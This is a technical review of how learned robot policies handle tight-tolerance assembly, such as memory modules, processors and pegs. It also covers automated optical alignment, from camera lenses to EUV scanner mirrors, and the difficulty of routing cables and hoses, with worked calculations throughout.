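Deng and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore combined demonstrations and real-robot practice in a much larger system, Facet-0, published in September 2026. It is a vision-language-action model, which is a policy that follows written instructions and is built on a pretrained image-and-text model. They trained it on about 1,000 hours of computer assembly on three types of robot, with force readings throughout. Some of the data come from teleoperation in which the operators could feel the contact forces, and the rest come from the robots' own attempts with occasional human help. The recordings cover processors, memory modules, disks and graphics cards, with an average of about 250 hours for each type of part.

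The model receives three camera views, an instruction, the position of the arm and gripper, and the last ten wrench (force and torque) readings. It outputs 50 small motions and predicts the wrench that should follow each one. The arm carries out the motions, while the predicted wrenches serve only to improve training. To predict them correctly, the model has to represent what a motion will do to the parts, such as whether a push will seat a memory module or press it against the rim of its slot. A model that only reads the current wrench gets this information only after the push.

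The next stage of training uses the robot's own attempts. A critic scores each planned motion together with its predicted wrench, because a clean insertion and a jam can look identical on camera and reach the same depth. The critic learns from a reward that Deng and colleagues calculate at every moment, which in simplified notation is

reward = C(1 + βt) − αf

C is 1 when the robot completes a step and 0 otherwise, and t is the unused fraction of the time allowed for that step. The term f is the fraction by which the measured wrench exceeds its limit, or zero if it stays within the limit. The constants α and β set the balance between force and speed. A robot that forces a part into place therefore scores lower than one that inserts it gently, even though both succeed.

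Training then gives extra weight to the best moments of each attempt. Deng and colleagues select these moments separately for contact and free movement. The robot spends little of each attempt in contact and makes slow progress there, so a single ranking would select mostly free movement, which it already does well.

In the last stage, local adaptation, the robot practices on the particular part. The large model stays fixed while a small extra policy learns on the robot. This small policy takes the large model's suggested motion and its summary of the scene, then picks its own target position within set limits. A person steps in when necessary, and the small policy also learns from interventions that worked. On memory modules, the robot reached a 90% success rate after about ten minutes. Below both policies, a conventional compliant controller adjusts the arm 200 times a second, so Facet-0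 still relies on force control.

Deng and colleagues tested Facet-0 on five tasks, with 20 attempts at each and the computer chassis in a new position every time. Clearances ranged from 0.10 to 0.30 mm. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot stayed within the force limits, which ranged from 8 newtons for seating a processor on its fragile pins to 70 newtons for pressing in a memory module. Facet-0 succeeded in 82% of attempts on average, compared with 15% for the best of five other models trained on the same data.

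That comparison includes the gains from practice on each task. The first stage of training gave a success rate of 16%, the critic raised it to 38%, and practice raised it to 82%. For a robot that has to do a job without practice, the relevant comparison is 38% against 15%.

The robot did worst at closing the lever that locks a processor into its socket, succeeding in 50% of attempts. The task takes two presses, and neither is easy. Before local adaptation, Facet-0 failed all 20 attempts. Levers, clamps and latches are common in machines that people have to open for servicing, so this result is discouraging for maintenance.

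In a further test, the robot had to install a memory module that was new to the model, with a different weight, stiffness and latch. After ten demonstrations and three hours of training, Facet-0 succeeded in 45% of attempts, and the other models in at most 5%. This is probably the best single indication of how such a system handles an unfamiliar part after half a day's work. Facet-0 did much better than the alternatives, but it still failed too often for factory use.

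### Why general models pick well and fail at contact

Deng and colleagues compared Facet-0 with models including π0.5, a general-purpose vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence. After training on the same 1,000 hours, π0.5 picked up the memory module in all 20 attempts but aligned it with the slot in only two. It picked up the graphics card 14 times and aligned it twice. All the models had pick-up rates of at least 60% and much lower rates for alignment.

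Picking up a part requires much less accuracy than inserting it. If the gripper opens 20 mm wider than the part, the fingers can arrive several millimetres off centre and still close around it. At the start of insertion, π0.5 had placed the part about 5 mm from the right position, far outside the range a normal chamfer can correct. Facet-0 was off by about 0.5 mm, which is still more than the clearance, so contact had to guide the part the rest of the way.

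When the gripper and the part block the cameras' view, a memory module that is slightly out of its seat can look just like one that is fully in. Force and torque measurements distinguish them, because in a jam the force keeps rising while the part stops moving.

Delay is another problem for general models, which plan a series of motions at once. π0.5 takes 150 milliseconds to produce a command, during which an arm moving at 20 mm per second travels 3 mm. Deng and colleagues observed that π0.5 continued a planned downward motion after the part had hit the rim. Facet-0 produces a command every 50 milliseconds and can back off, move sideways and try again.

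Giving π0.5 the wrench readings as an extra input did not improve its success rate, which was 10% without them and 9% with them. Deng and colleagues point out that ordinary imitation training does little to make a model use six force values among thousands of visual ones.

Touch readings helped a smaller policy, ACT, more. In *PACE*, a study from the electronics company Xiaomi, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to insert a key, two power plugs, a USB plug and an Ethernet plug, with about 160 demonstrations of each. ACT succeeded in 10% of attempts with cameras alone and 46% with touch added. PACE also uses sudden changes in touch to correct the next quarter of a second of planned motion. It succeeded in 91% of attempts, and in 67% without that correction. π0, an earlier version of π0.5, succeeded in 19% after training on the same demonstrations. General models therefore seem to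 need a fast connection between touch and motion more than better object recognition.

### Comparing the results

The table shows results for real robots. "Touch" means sensors in the fingertips, and "force" means a sensor in the wrist unless stated otherwise.

| Study | Part | Clearance | Sensing during the task | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Memory module | 0.18 mm | Cameras, force | 20 | 95% |
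| | Processor | 0.10 mm | Cameras, force | 20 | 85% |
| | Disk | 0.30 mm | Cameras, force | 20 | 95% |
| | Graphics card | 0.18 mm | Cameras, force | 20 | 85% |
| | Socket lever | 0.10 mm | Cameras, force | 20 | 50% |
| Ma and colleagues | Pegs of four shapes | 0.02 mm | Fingertip force, recorded hole position | 80 | 94% |
| | Seven connectors and a gear | Varied | Fingertip force, recorded hole position | 160 | 95% |
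| Meng and colleagues | Pegs of five shapes | 0.05 mm | Cameras (touch in training only) | 75 | 67% |
| Ruan and colleagues | Round peg | 0.1 mm | Cameras, touch | 20 in the 3 mm test | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | Round peg | 0.1 mm | Cameras, touch | 25 | 84% |
| | Hexagonal peg | 0.1 mm | Cameras, touch | 25 | 76% |
| | Key and four plugs | Varied | Cameras, touch | 150 | 91% |

The results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods because the studies set different tasks and defined success differently. The robots of Ma and colleagues started with the part in the gripper and a recorded position for the hole. Those of Meng and colleagues had to find and grasp the peg first, so a bad grasp, which couldn't occur in the study by Ma and colleagues, counted as a failed insertion. Deng and colleagues also count an attempt as a failure if the force exceeds the limit, whereas Chen and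 colleagues require only that the part is stably inserted or the plug works.

Clearance is also an incomplete measure of difficulty, because the part's size, chamfer and material matter too. The ranking of shapes by difficulty differs between studies. In tests by Meng and colleagues, the round peg was the hardest, with 7 successes in 15 attempts, and the triangular peg was the easiest, with 14. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the round peg never failed and the triangular peg failed most often.

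Some of these differences are probably due to chance. A robot that succeeds in 17 of 20 attempts could have a true success rate from about 64% to 95%, and one that succeeds in all 20 could still have a true rate of 84%.

The fairest comparison comes from ManipulationNet, a benchmark that supplies research teams with identical pegs and boards made under the supervision of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. On its round peg with 0.1 mm clearance, Ruan and colleagues report a success rate of 80% and Chen and colleagues 84%, which is no real difference. In an official evaluation, Ma and colleagues completed all 20 of the benchmark's holes, including five with 0.02 mm clearance. This is the strongest evidence that a learned policy can make very tight fits, because the team neither chose nor made the parts.

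### General-purpose robot models in late 2026

Large companies are also improving general-purpose models quickly. Google DeepMind's newest is a vision-language-action model, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from 0% for the previous model. Success rose from 29% to 75% at taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. All of these tasks involve contact, so general models are getting better at contact tasks, but these ones require only the tolerances of a kitchen or workshop.

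*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial of the same model at two Mercedes-Benz car plants, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. DeepMind reports a success rate of 96%, but has not disclosed the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept up with the line. The robot also sorted parts rather than assembling them, which corresponds to the picking stage of Deng and colleagues' tests, where other models already did fairly well.

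NVIDIA's GR00T 2, also from November, needs few demonstrations. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports an average success rate of 71% over 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95% after five. If that held for tight fits, it would remove much of the work of preparing a robot. However, an average over 50 mixed tasks doesn't establish what clearance the model can handle, and an earlier GR00T model succeeded in only 4% of attempts in Deng and colleagues' tests. Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial use. Server assembly includes many of the same parts as the Facet-0 tests, so success rates from Foxconn would be especially useful.

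Robots succeed less often in unfamiliar places. The American company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on humanoid robots in 30 homes that were new to them, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. A service robot that travels between fabs would face a milder form of this problem, since fabs are much more orderly than homes.

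Demonstrations without a success rate are weaker evidence. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) described how Apollo 2 followed an instruction to put a watering can in a bin on a bottom shelf. This shows that one model can control the robot as it walks, bends and grasps, but one success gives little idea of how often it would fail.

Some companies use general AI models to write the robot's program instead of moving its arm. In October 2026, the founder of MicroFactory, an industrial automation start-up, described a customer project in which general models produced the control scheme and a dedicated program carried out the work, according to 钛媒体's *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付*. This is the company's own account of a single project. The approach is still promising for toolmaking, because a model that can choose search patterns and force limits from a drawing would save engineering time without having to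 react to contact itself.

### What would transfer to a scanner module

The parts of a scanner module that most resemble those in these experiments are small, rigid ones that go into an accessible hole from above, such as dowels, light brackets and plugs. For such parts, a clearance of 0.02 mm no longer rules out a learned policy. Most of the tests used light research arms, but the methods don't depend on them. *ContactDP* (2026), for example, describes tests with an industrial Mitsubishi arm on connectors that fit only one way round.

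Heavier parts are harder to assemble. The heaviest part in these tests was probably the graphics card, at around a kilogram. A 20 kg part pulls on the wrist sensor with about 196 newtons. If it tilts by one degree, its weight adds a sideways reading of 3.4 newtons, which is more than the average peak contact force of 2.65 newtons in one of Ma and colleagues' tests. The robot would need to know the part's weight and balance very accurately to tell contact from tilt. A hoist or counterweight that carries the load would probably work better, and would also allow a smaller arm.

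To assemble fragile parts successfully, a robot must also avoid damaging them. A connector can still work after scraping its way in, but scraping might ruin a coated or polished surface. Facet-0's limit of 8 newtons for a processor suggests that learned policies can be gentle, and Meng and colleagues' results suggest that touch sensing makes them gentler. But Deng and colleagues state that their system does not guarantee a maximum force. For an expensive part, engineers would want a separate safeguard, such as a springy mount that gives way before the part breaks.

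Practice is also a problem if every failure might damage something. A robot could learn on a cheap metal copy with the same mating surfaces, or in simulation. The copy would need to match the original's weight and stiffness fairly well, because the new memory module differed in both, among other things, and Facet-0 installed it in only 45% of attempts.

None of Facet-0's five tasks involves a screw, though Deng and colleagues include fastening among the phases they label in their recordings. Fastening is a fairly small obstacle, however, because factories already use powered screwdrivers that stop at a set torque and record it. The learned policy would only have to put the screw in straight and start the thread, and Ma and colleagues cite an earlier system, FORGE, that learned to thread nuts. Setting the right torque still matters, because the clamping force it produces depends on friction.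 Tightening a 6 mm screw to 10 newton-metres gives a clamping force of roughly 8,000 newtons, but a drop of oil on the thread could raise that considerably. Neither a technician nor a robot can correct for this by feel.

Low production volumes are harder to overcome. If ten demonstrations and three hours of training take half a working day, preparing a robot for 1,000 different fits would take a little over two person-years. At two days per fit, it would take about nine. The saving is worthwhile only if the robot then succeeds far more often than 45% of the time. The 1,000 hours of recordings used for Facet-0 covered only four kinds of part in a product that factories make by the million. ASML sells only a few hundred systems a year, so it could not collect that much data from its normal work.

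Low volumes also make it slow to prove that a robot is reliable enough. An engineer needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If a factory makes a joint 50 times a year, 300 successes would take six years of production, so most of the testing would have to be on copies of the joint.

The approach of Ma and colleagues looks the most suitable for scanner assembly. ASML and its suppliers have drawings of their parts, which they could use to train a policy in simulation without using up any hardware, and a single policy worked on eight unfamiliar fits without retraining. A person would still have to guide the arm to each hole once, which takes minutes. The policy would also need to control tilt and work in directions other than straight down, and engineers could test both additions on a bench before using the robot on a real module.

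## Aligning optics by robot

A robot needs to measure light as well as force to align a mirror or lens. It can feel when a dowel touches the bottom of its hole, but a mirror or lens is in the right place when the light behaves as the designer intended. That place can differ from the position on the drawing because of small errors in the glass, the mount and the neighbouring parts.

### Passive and active alignment

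In passive alignment, the shape of the mount fixes the position of the optical part. A technician places a lens in a machined barrel, adds a spacer and a retaining ring, and does not adjust the lens afterward. A kinematic coupling also fixes the part's position, but more precisely. For a robot, passive alignment is the same as ordinary assembly, except that the part is fragile.

In active alignment, a person or machine adjusts a part while measuring the light that passes through or reflects from it. *Towards Real-world Lens Active Alignment with Unlabeled Data via Domain Adaptation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that makers of high-end lenses now depend on this method because errors in machining and assembly add up. If five stacked parts each contribute a random error of 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), the last one typically ends up about 11 micrometres out of place.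 Parts in precision lenses often need to be positioned to within less than a micrometre.

Many products use both methods. The mount brings the part close, and active alignment does the rest.

### Correcting a tilted mirror

If a robot installs a flat mirror on a mount 50 mm wide and leaves one edge 0.1 mm too high, the mirror tilts by 0.1/50 radians, or 2 milliradians, which is about a ninth of a degree. Reflection doubles the error because the tilt changes both the angle at which light arrives and the angle at which it leaves. The reflected beam is therefore off by 4 milliradians and misses a target one metre away by 4 mm.

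To get the beam within 0.01 mm of the target by placement alone, the robot would have to level the mount to 0.00025 mm. That is 400 times finer than 0.1 mm, and far beyond what an ordinary robot arm can do.

Feedback from the light makes the task much easier. Suppose the mount has an adjusting screw at its edge that advances 0.25 mm per turn. One full turn tilts the mirror by 5 milliradians and should move the spot by 10 mm. The robot turns the screw by a tenth of a turn, and a camera records that the spot has moved from 4.0 mm off target to 3.1 mm. The real response is therefore 9 mm per turn, perhaps because of slack in the thread. The next correction is

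3.1/9 = 0.34 turns

If an error remains, the robot measures and corrects again. An error of 0.01 mm at the camera corresponds to about a third of a degree of screw rotation, which a small geared motor can produce. The robot does not need values for the original tilt, the distance to the camera or the exact pitch of the screw.

Real optical systems have several adjustments that affect each other. A computer can still measure how each one changes the light, then solve for all the corrections together. If the response is too irregular for that, the computer can search for good settings by trial. One common method, Bayesian optimisation, builds a statistical model from the measurements so far and uses it to choose the next setting.

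All this assumes that some light already reaches the detector and that the part stays in place afterwards. Both are often harder to achieve than the correction.

### Finding the first signal

Joining an optical fibre to another fibre or a chip is a good example of the first problem. If two matching beams of radius w are offset sideways by a distance d, the fraction of light that passes from one to the other is approximately

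exp(−d²/w²)

For an ordinary telecommunications fibre, w is about 5 micrometres. An offset of 1 micrometre lets 96% of the light through, 5 micrometres 37%, and 20 micrometres about one part in ten million. At 100 micrometres, a typical error for a good robot arm, there is practically no signal. Small movements in any direction make no measurable difference, so the robot cannot detect which direction improves the alignment.

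The robot can search in a spiral, as it would for a hole. With turns 10 micrometres apart and a speed of 1 mm per second, it can cover a circle of 0.1 mm radius in about three seconds. But if the tilt is also unknown, and the robot has to try ten settings in each of two directions, the search takes five minutes. If it also has to try ten distances from the chip, the search takes nearly an hour.

Engineers therefore try to avoid blind searches, either by using a camera to bring the parts close or by adding a second source of feedback. *Volumetric Evanescent Edge Coupling for Fiber-to-Chip Optical I/O* (2026) describes chips with extra light detectors used only to measure how much light gets in during assembly. It proposes measuring reflected light instead, with an external camera that would take up no space on the chip.

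### Locking the part and checking for drift

Fixing an aligned part in place can move it. Tightening a screw may twist the mount. Adhesive shrinks as it hardens, so a layer 50 micrometres thick that shrinks by 1% can pull a part 0.5 micrometres out of position. In an ordinary fibre, where the beam has a radius of about 5 micrometres, that movement loses about 1% of the light. Beams on a chip can be much narrower, and at a radius of 1.5 micrometres the loss is about 10%.

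A machine that makes thousands of identical products can measure how far the parts shift on average and position each one to compensate. It can also hold the part while ultraviolet light hardens the adhesive. Both are harder for a product that a factory makes only a few times a year, because there is less data on the shift. It may also be impossible to undo a bad joint without destroying an expensive part.

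The part can also move later, as temperatures change and stresses in the joint relax. *Laser Structured Optical Interposer for Ultra-dense Vertical Coupling of Multi-core Fibers* (2025) reports that a bonded fibre connection lost less than 0.1 decibels, or about 2% of the light, over two weeks. That is a good result, but two weeks is a short test for chipmaking tools, some of which stay in use for 30 years.

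### MIT's optics robots

Most active alignment machines handle one kind of product. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tried to automate optics experiments, which scientists normally build by hand from separate mirrors and lenses and then take apart. This work resembles building chipmaking tools in that each setup is different and the parts need repeated adjustment.

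In *AI-Driven Robotics for Optics* (2025), Uddin, Vaidya and colleagues used one language model to design the optical layout and another to write the robot's instructions. A seven-jointed arm then placed the parts on a table. The robot built a Michelson interferometer, which splits a beam in two, sends each half to a mirror and recombines them. It blocked each path in turn and adjusted the mirrors until both beams landed in the centre of the camera image. The overlapping beams then produced a stable interference pattern. The robot also built a simple system of two lenses and a pinhole for cleaning up a laser beam.

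The manufacturer lists the arm's repeatability as ±0.1 mm. When Uddin and colleagues had it carry an object back and forth between two points 5 cm apart, they measured a placement precision of only ±0.5 mm and ±0.2 degrees. An angular error of 0.2 degrees would send a reflected beam 7 mm off target at one metre, so the robot could not have aligned the interferometer by placement alone.

To make the fine adjustments, the arm picked up a motorised tool with two hexagonal keys and inserted the keys into the screws on a mirror mount. The tool rotated the keys as it moved forward, which helped them slip into the sockets. After each adjustment, it turned the keys back slightly so that they would not bind on the way out, since pulling on a stuck key could undo the alignment.

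The MIT group described a harder task in *A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery* (Choi, Vaidya and colleagues, March 2026). The robot started with ten optical components scattered on a table and built a working laser. The core of the laser was a cavity, in which light bounces between two mirrors and passes repeatedly through a crystal that amplifies it. A second laser, the pump, supplied the energy.

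The first-signal problem is especially severe in this task because the cavity produces no laser light until the mirrors, lens and crystal are nearly right. Choi and colleagues used the pump beam as a guide instead. The robot first measured the beam's path by moving a camera along it. It then placed one cavity mirror, tested how the beam responded to a small sideways movement, and calculated the correction as in the screw example. Next it adjusted that mirror's angle, added the lens, placed and aligned the second mirror, and finally inserted the crystal.

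To align the second mirror's angle, the robot compared the direct beam with a fainter one that had bounced between the mirrors. It subtracted an earlier image of the direct beam to make the faint one visible, then used Bayesian optimisation to bring the two together. This worked from all ten starting positions the team tried and took an average of 5.5 rounds of adjustment.

With position feedback, the remaining placement errors were ±0.28 mm for one mirror and ±0.074 mm for the lens. The mirror's error was nearly three times the arm's listed precision of ±0.1 mm, but the laser still worked because the mirror could be slightly off to one side as long as its angle was right, and motorised screws set the angle. The crystal tolerated less error. In one test with a deliberately misaligned mirror, laser light appeared only while the crystal was between 1.2 and 1.4 degrees on the robot's scale.

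Choi and colleagues also tested whether the robot could repair the laser:

| Disturbance | Recoveries | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Lens moved by about a centimetre | 10 of 10 | 2.83 minutes |
| Four mirror screws turned by 30 to 60 degrees each | 9 of 10 | 3.05 minutes |

In the first test, the robot compared the positions of the parts with its records, put the lens back, and made small adjustments if the laser did not restart. Putting the lens back once was enough in four of the ten trials. The second test simulated drift, although real drift would usually be smaller and slower. The robot had to restore the alignment by measuring the beam, which took 12 rounds on average, though the number varied widely.

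These are good results for such a sensitive device, but each comes from only ten trials, so the true success rates could be as low as 72% and 60%. Choi and colleagues do not give a success rate for building the complete laser.

To prepare, people had also put each component in a 3D-printed housing with a standard shape for the gripper, a visual marker for the cameras and a magnetic base. They had calibrated the cameras, set up the pump laser and supplied the layout. The motorised tool fitted standard adjustment knobs, but someone had to design its couplings. In a scanner, a robot would have to work with whatever surfaces and screws the designers had provided. 3D-printed plastic would be a poor choice in a vacuum because it can give off vapours that contaminate mirrors.

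In Photonics Online's *Robotic Lab Sets Up And Runs Optics Experiments On Demand*, Vaidya describes the mirror-adjusting tool as "at least as precise as a human" and in reality much more precise. This is plausible, since a motor can make smaller and more consistent turns than fingers can, but the March study did not directly compare the tool with people.

A later system from the same group saves and restores whole setups. In *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory*, Vaidya, Silva and colleagues (2026) had the robot switch between arrangements of lenses and polarisers in five experiments. It completed all 15 restorations without help, in 12% to 28% of the time needed to rebuild the setup from scratch. But a saved setup records only the positions and settings of the parts. The robot may still have to realign the beam afterwards, because the beam can be off its original path even when a part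 is back in its recorded position.

An inexpensive arm can do precise optical work if it has a good signal and a fine adjustment to turn. The arm can lift 3.5 kg, which is enough for small sensor optics and beam-steering mirrors but not for the large mirrors of an EUV scanner.

### Camera lenses

Factories already align camera lenses automatically in huge numbers. A machine holds the lens over the image sensor, projects test patterns through it and adjusts the lens in five or six directions until the image is sharp in the centre and at the corners. It then hardens the adhesive with ultraviolet light.

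The German company TRIOPTICS makes machines for this work. Its brochure *ProCam® TT* (2025) lists a cycle time of under ten seconds, or 360 cameras an hour, with precision at the level of micrometres in position and less than a sixtieth of a degree in angle. A sixtieth of a degree is about 0.3 milliradians, roughly a seventh of the tilt in the mirror example. TRIOPTICS's *ProCam camera modules active alignment and testing* lists 12 seconds and 300 cameras an hour for the same machine, depending on the camera.

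A smaller machine takes 30 seconds to apply and inspect the adhesive, align the camera and harden the joint, according to TRIOPTICS's *ProCam® Lab and ProCam® Compact expands product portfolio for camera production* (2022). TRIOPTICS designed it for factories that make around half a million cameras a year. If every system ASML sold in 2025 needed one such camera, the machine could align all the cameras in four and a half hours. These methods are therefore fast enough for toolmaking, but it is difficult to pay for the grippers, test patterns and software when a part has so few copies.

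Better software might reduce that cost. The usual search moves the lens, measures the image and repeats, which takes time. A neural network can estimate the error from a blurred image and correct it in one step, but training it normally requires many images of real lenses at known positions. A technician first has to find the best position by hand, and the machine then photographs the lens at a grid of points around that position.

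Li and colleagues replaced most of this work with simulation. They trained a network on images of 11 simulated lenses, ten of which had random manufacturing errors, and on a small number of real images taken at unknown positions. From the real images, the network learned what the machine's pictures look like, including their blur and noise.

They then tested it on 17 real security-camera lenses, each up to 30 micrometres off centre in either direction. The average error was 2.03 micrometres, compared with 4.08 for a network trained only on simulation and 1.85 for one trained on carefully labelled images of three real lenses. The method cut the time for collecting real images by 98.7%. The team counted a lens as aligned if it was within 2 micrometres in both directions, so the machine would often have to measure and correct again. The test covered only sideways errors, but a production machine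 also has to correct tilt and focus.

Burkhardt, Schmähling and colleagues (2025), in *Active Alignments of Lens Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to choose a sequence of movements instead of a single correction. A sequence helps when two different errors produce the same image, because the policy can make a move that may be wrong and use the resulting change in the image to identify the error.

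Burkhardt and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, with systems of two or three lenses. They varied the position of each lens and made the simulated robot's movements slightly inaccurate. In all six test conditions, with 100 trials in each, the policy reached the target region in fewer than ten steps on average. It was faster than Bayesian optimisation, even though the team gave the optimisation methods only about 8% of the space to search. But those methods started afresh on each lens system, while the policy had already trained for five days on powerful graphics processors.

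That training took 1.5 million steps. If a policy learned on a real scanner and each measurement of the optics took one minute, the same number of steps would take almost three years. Reinforcement learning is therefore realistic for scanner optics only with an accurate simulation. Optics is relatively well suited to simulation, because light is much easier to simulate than friction between a peg and a hole.

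### Fibres and chips

Photonic chips, which process light as well as electricity, need tighter alignment than most cameras. Manufacturers connect them to fibres, often in arrays, and each fibre must line up with a tiny light channel on the chip. PIC Magazine's *How PI enables PICs*, written by a maker of positioning equipment, puts the required accuracy at better than a micrometre. It also notes that aligning one channel at a time becomes slow as the number of channels grows.

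Packaging, assembly and testing, which include alignment, make up 70% to 80% of the cost of a silicon photonic chip, according to *Graded Index Couplers for Next Generation Chip-to-Chip and Fiber-to-Chip Photonic Packaging* (2025). The paper identifies active alignment and bonding with adhesive as a main reason why production is hard to scale up.

The demand comes mostly from data centres, where manufacturers want to put optical connections right beside the processor. Aerotech, an American motion-control company, says one such module may need 100 or more active alignments. At ten seconds each, 100 alignments would take about 17 minutes. In 2026, Aerotech and two partners introduced a machine that measures several channels at once and moves the parts in all six directions. PIC Magazine's *Aerotech, Santec, and SENKO launch revolutionary alignment system for co-packaged optics* reports that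 the machine gets within 0.2 decibels of the best possible connection, a loss of at most 5% of the light. By the formula above, that allows an offset of about 1 micrometre for a beam with a radius of 5 micrometres, and 0.3 micrometres for one with a radius of 1.5 micrometres.

These machines usually divide the movement between a coarse stage and a fine one. In *A Photonic Integrated Light Generation, Control, and Delivery Engine* (2026), researchers used a custom machine to attach small lasers to a chip. An electric gripper picked up the laser, a six-legged platform brought it close, and a stage driven by piezoelectric crystals made the final adjustment. The laser had to be on to provide a signal, but its heat could disturb the measurement, so the team ran it in short pulses that added up to 1% of the time. After alignment, only 36% of the light entered the chip. Even the best position can't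 make up for beams of different shapes or other losses in the design.

Automation in this industry is also less standardised than in camera production. Optics & Photonics News' *AI Factories* reported in late 2025 that photonics still had no standard technology and production line for large-scale integration. Its example is ficonTEC, an established supplier that has mainly built custom machines. Toolmakers are used to buying custom equipment, so the lack of a standard may matter less to them than to companies that want to make millions of cheap chips.

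### The optics of a scanner

Lithography has by far the strictest requirements. The German company Zeiss makes the projection optics for ASML's EUV scanners, in which a series of curved mirrors, typically six, forms a reduced image of the reticle on the wafer. By a common rule of thumb, an optical system is close to perfect if the light waves deviate from their ideal shape by less than a fourteenth of a wavelength. For EUV light, that is about 1 nanometre. Reflection doubles the effect of any bump on a mirror, and the errors of six mirrors add up, so each surface has to be accurate to about

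1/(2 × √6) = 0.2 nanometres

which is roughly the width of an atom. Chipmakers want better than this rule of thumb, so the real requirement is even tighter.

Engineers measure such surfaces with interferometers. The instrument sends one beam to the mirror and another to a reference surface, then combines them to produce bright and dark bands. With red laser light at 633 nanometres, the pattern shifts by one band for every 316 nanometres of height. To detect an error of 0.2 nanometres, the instrument has to locate a band to within about 1/1,600 of the spacing between bands. It does this by shifting the pattern in small steps and comparing many images, in a chamber that keeps vibration and temperature changes very low.

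Once the mirrors are together, engineers measure the combined error of the whole system. Software breaks this error down into standard shapes, such as a loss of focus or a comet-like smear called coma. If w₀ is the list of measured errors, x is the list of mirror movements and S is a table of how much each movement changes each error, the result after adjustment is

w = w₀ + Sx

The software calculates the movements that make w as small as possible. This is the same calculation as for the mirror and screw, but with up to 36 adjustments, because each of the six mirrors can shift in three directions and rotate about three axes. The software also has to keep the movements small, because some combinations of movements have almost the same effect on the image. Otherwise, it could move two mirrors far out of position to cancel each other's errors.

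In a working scanner, small actuators make these movements. A sensor near the wafer measures the quality of the projected light, and control software adjusts the mirrors without anyone opening the machine. The adjustments have to continue because each mirror warms up as it absorbs roughly a third of the EUV light that hits it. Older scanners that use lenses make similar corrections by moving lens elements and, in some models, by heating the glass in a controlled way.

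The final alignment is too fine to do by hand. If a mirror one metre from the wafer tilted by 0.35 billionths of a radian, the image would move by 0.7 nanometres, the entire overlay allowance of the newest High-NA scanner. That tilt is about six million times smaller than the 2 milliradians in the mirror example. Better robot hands would not help at this stage, because sensors and actuators already do the alignment.

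People are still needed for the mechanical work around alignment. They have to fit the mirrors, frames, sensors and actuators together, connect them, and position everything closely enough for the actuators to make the final adjustments. Much of this is rigid assembly, which robots can increasingly do, but the parts are very expensive and sometimes very heavy.

It is not clear from public information how much of this work Zeiss and ASML have already automated. Three unknowns would make a large difference to a robot: how large a positioning error a mirror's actuators can correct, how often engineers have to remove and refit a mirror after a measurement, and how much special lifting equipment guides the parts. If the actuators could correct an error of 0.1 mm, a good arm with a guiding fixture might be accurate enough. If they could correct only 0.01 mm, the mirror would need an intermediate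 adjustment, such as a screw or a spacer ground to the right thickness.

Scanners and inspection tools also contain many smaller optical parts, such as position sensors, cameras and mirrors that steer laser beams. Aligning these parts is the most promising job for a robot like MIT's, because they are light and a detector can usually provide feedback. Such robots could also be useful where people shouldn't be present. Uddin and colleagues suggest using them to monitor beams in high-power laser and X-ray facilities, and the powerful laser that drives an EUV light source presents a similar hazard.

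For some of these parts, a permanent motor on each adjusting screw would be simpler than a robot. A university laboratory might not want to buy motors for hundreds of mounts, but they cost very little compared with a scanner. A robot makes more sense for screws that need turning only once, during assembly, or where a motor would add too much heat, wiring or risk of failure.

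## Cables, hoses, seals and cramped spaces

The actuators and sensors that align a scanner's mirrors need power and often cooling, so someone has to install cables and hoses around them. According to ASML's *EUV Technician Cabin Assy* listing, technicians route and secure wiring, hoses and ducting inside machine cabins, then do basic tests. A robot that can fit a steel pin with 0.02 mm of clearance may still fail to push a soft cable into a clip with millimetres of clearance, because the cable bends away.

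### Why flexible parts are harder than rigid ones

Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid part. If the gripper holds one end firmly, the robot can calculate where the other end is. A cable takes more numbers to describe. *SILO* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates it as a chain of rigid links with three rotating joints between each pair of neighbours. A chain of 20 links has 57 joint angles, and the robot directly controls only the links near its gripper.

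Small errors in length also cause large errors in shape. If a cable between two clips is slightly longer than the distance L between them, by an amount s, it bows out by about

√(3Ls/8)

With clips 200 mm apart, 1 mm of surplus cable makes the cable bow out by nearly 9 mm, which could be enough to touch a moving stage. The surplus changes whenever the robot pulls on another part of the cable. The camera may not capture this, because the gripper hides the nearest part of the cable and the machine's frame hides much of the rest.

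When a technician routes a cable bundle, a twist at the first clip can carry through the later clips and leave the connector at the far end facing the wrong way. Bending the bundle too tightly can damage the wires inside without leaving a mark.

A coolant hose is stiffer and pushes back like a spring. If one end is fixed and the robot moves the other sideways by a distance δ, the force is roughly

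F = 3EIδ/L³

where L is the free length, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the cross-section. Take a rubber hose 20 mm wide with a 12 mm bore and an E of 10 newtons per square millimetre. Moving its end by 30 mm takes 0.8 newtons if the free length is 200 mm, but 6 newtons if it is 100 mm. The larger force is more than twice the average peak contact force in one of the rigid insertion tests by Ma and colleagues. A robot pushing a short hose onto a fitting therefore can't easily tell from its wrist sensor whether the hose or the fitting is resisting.

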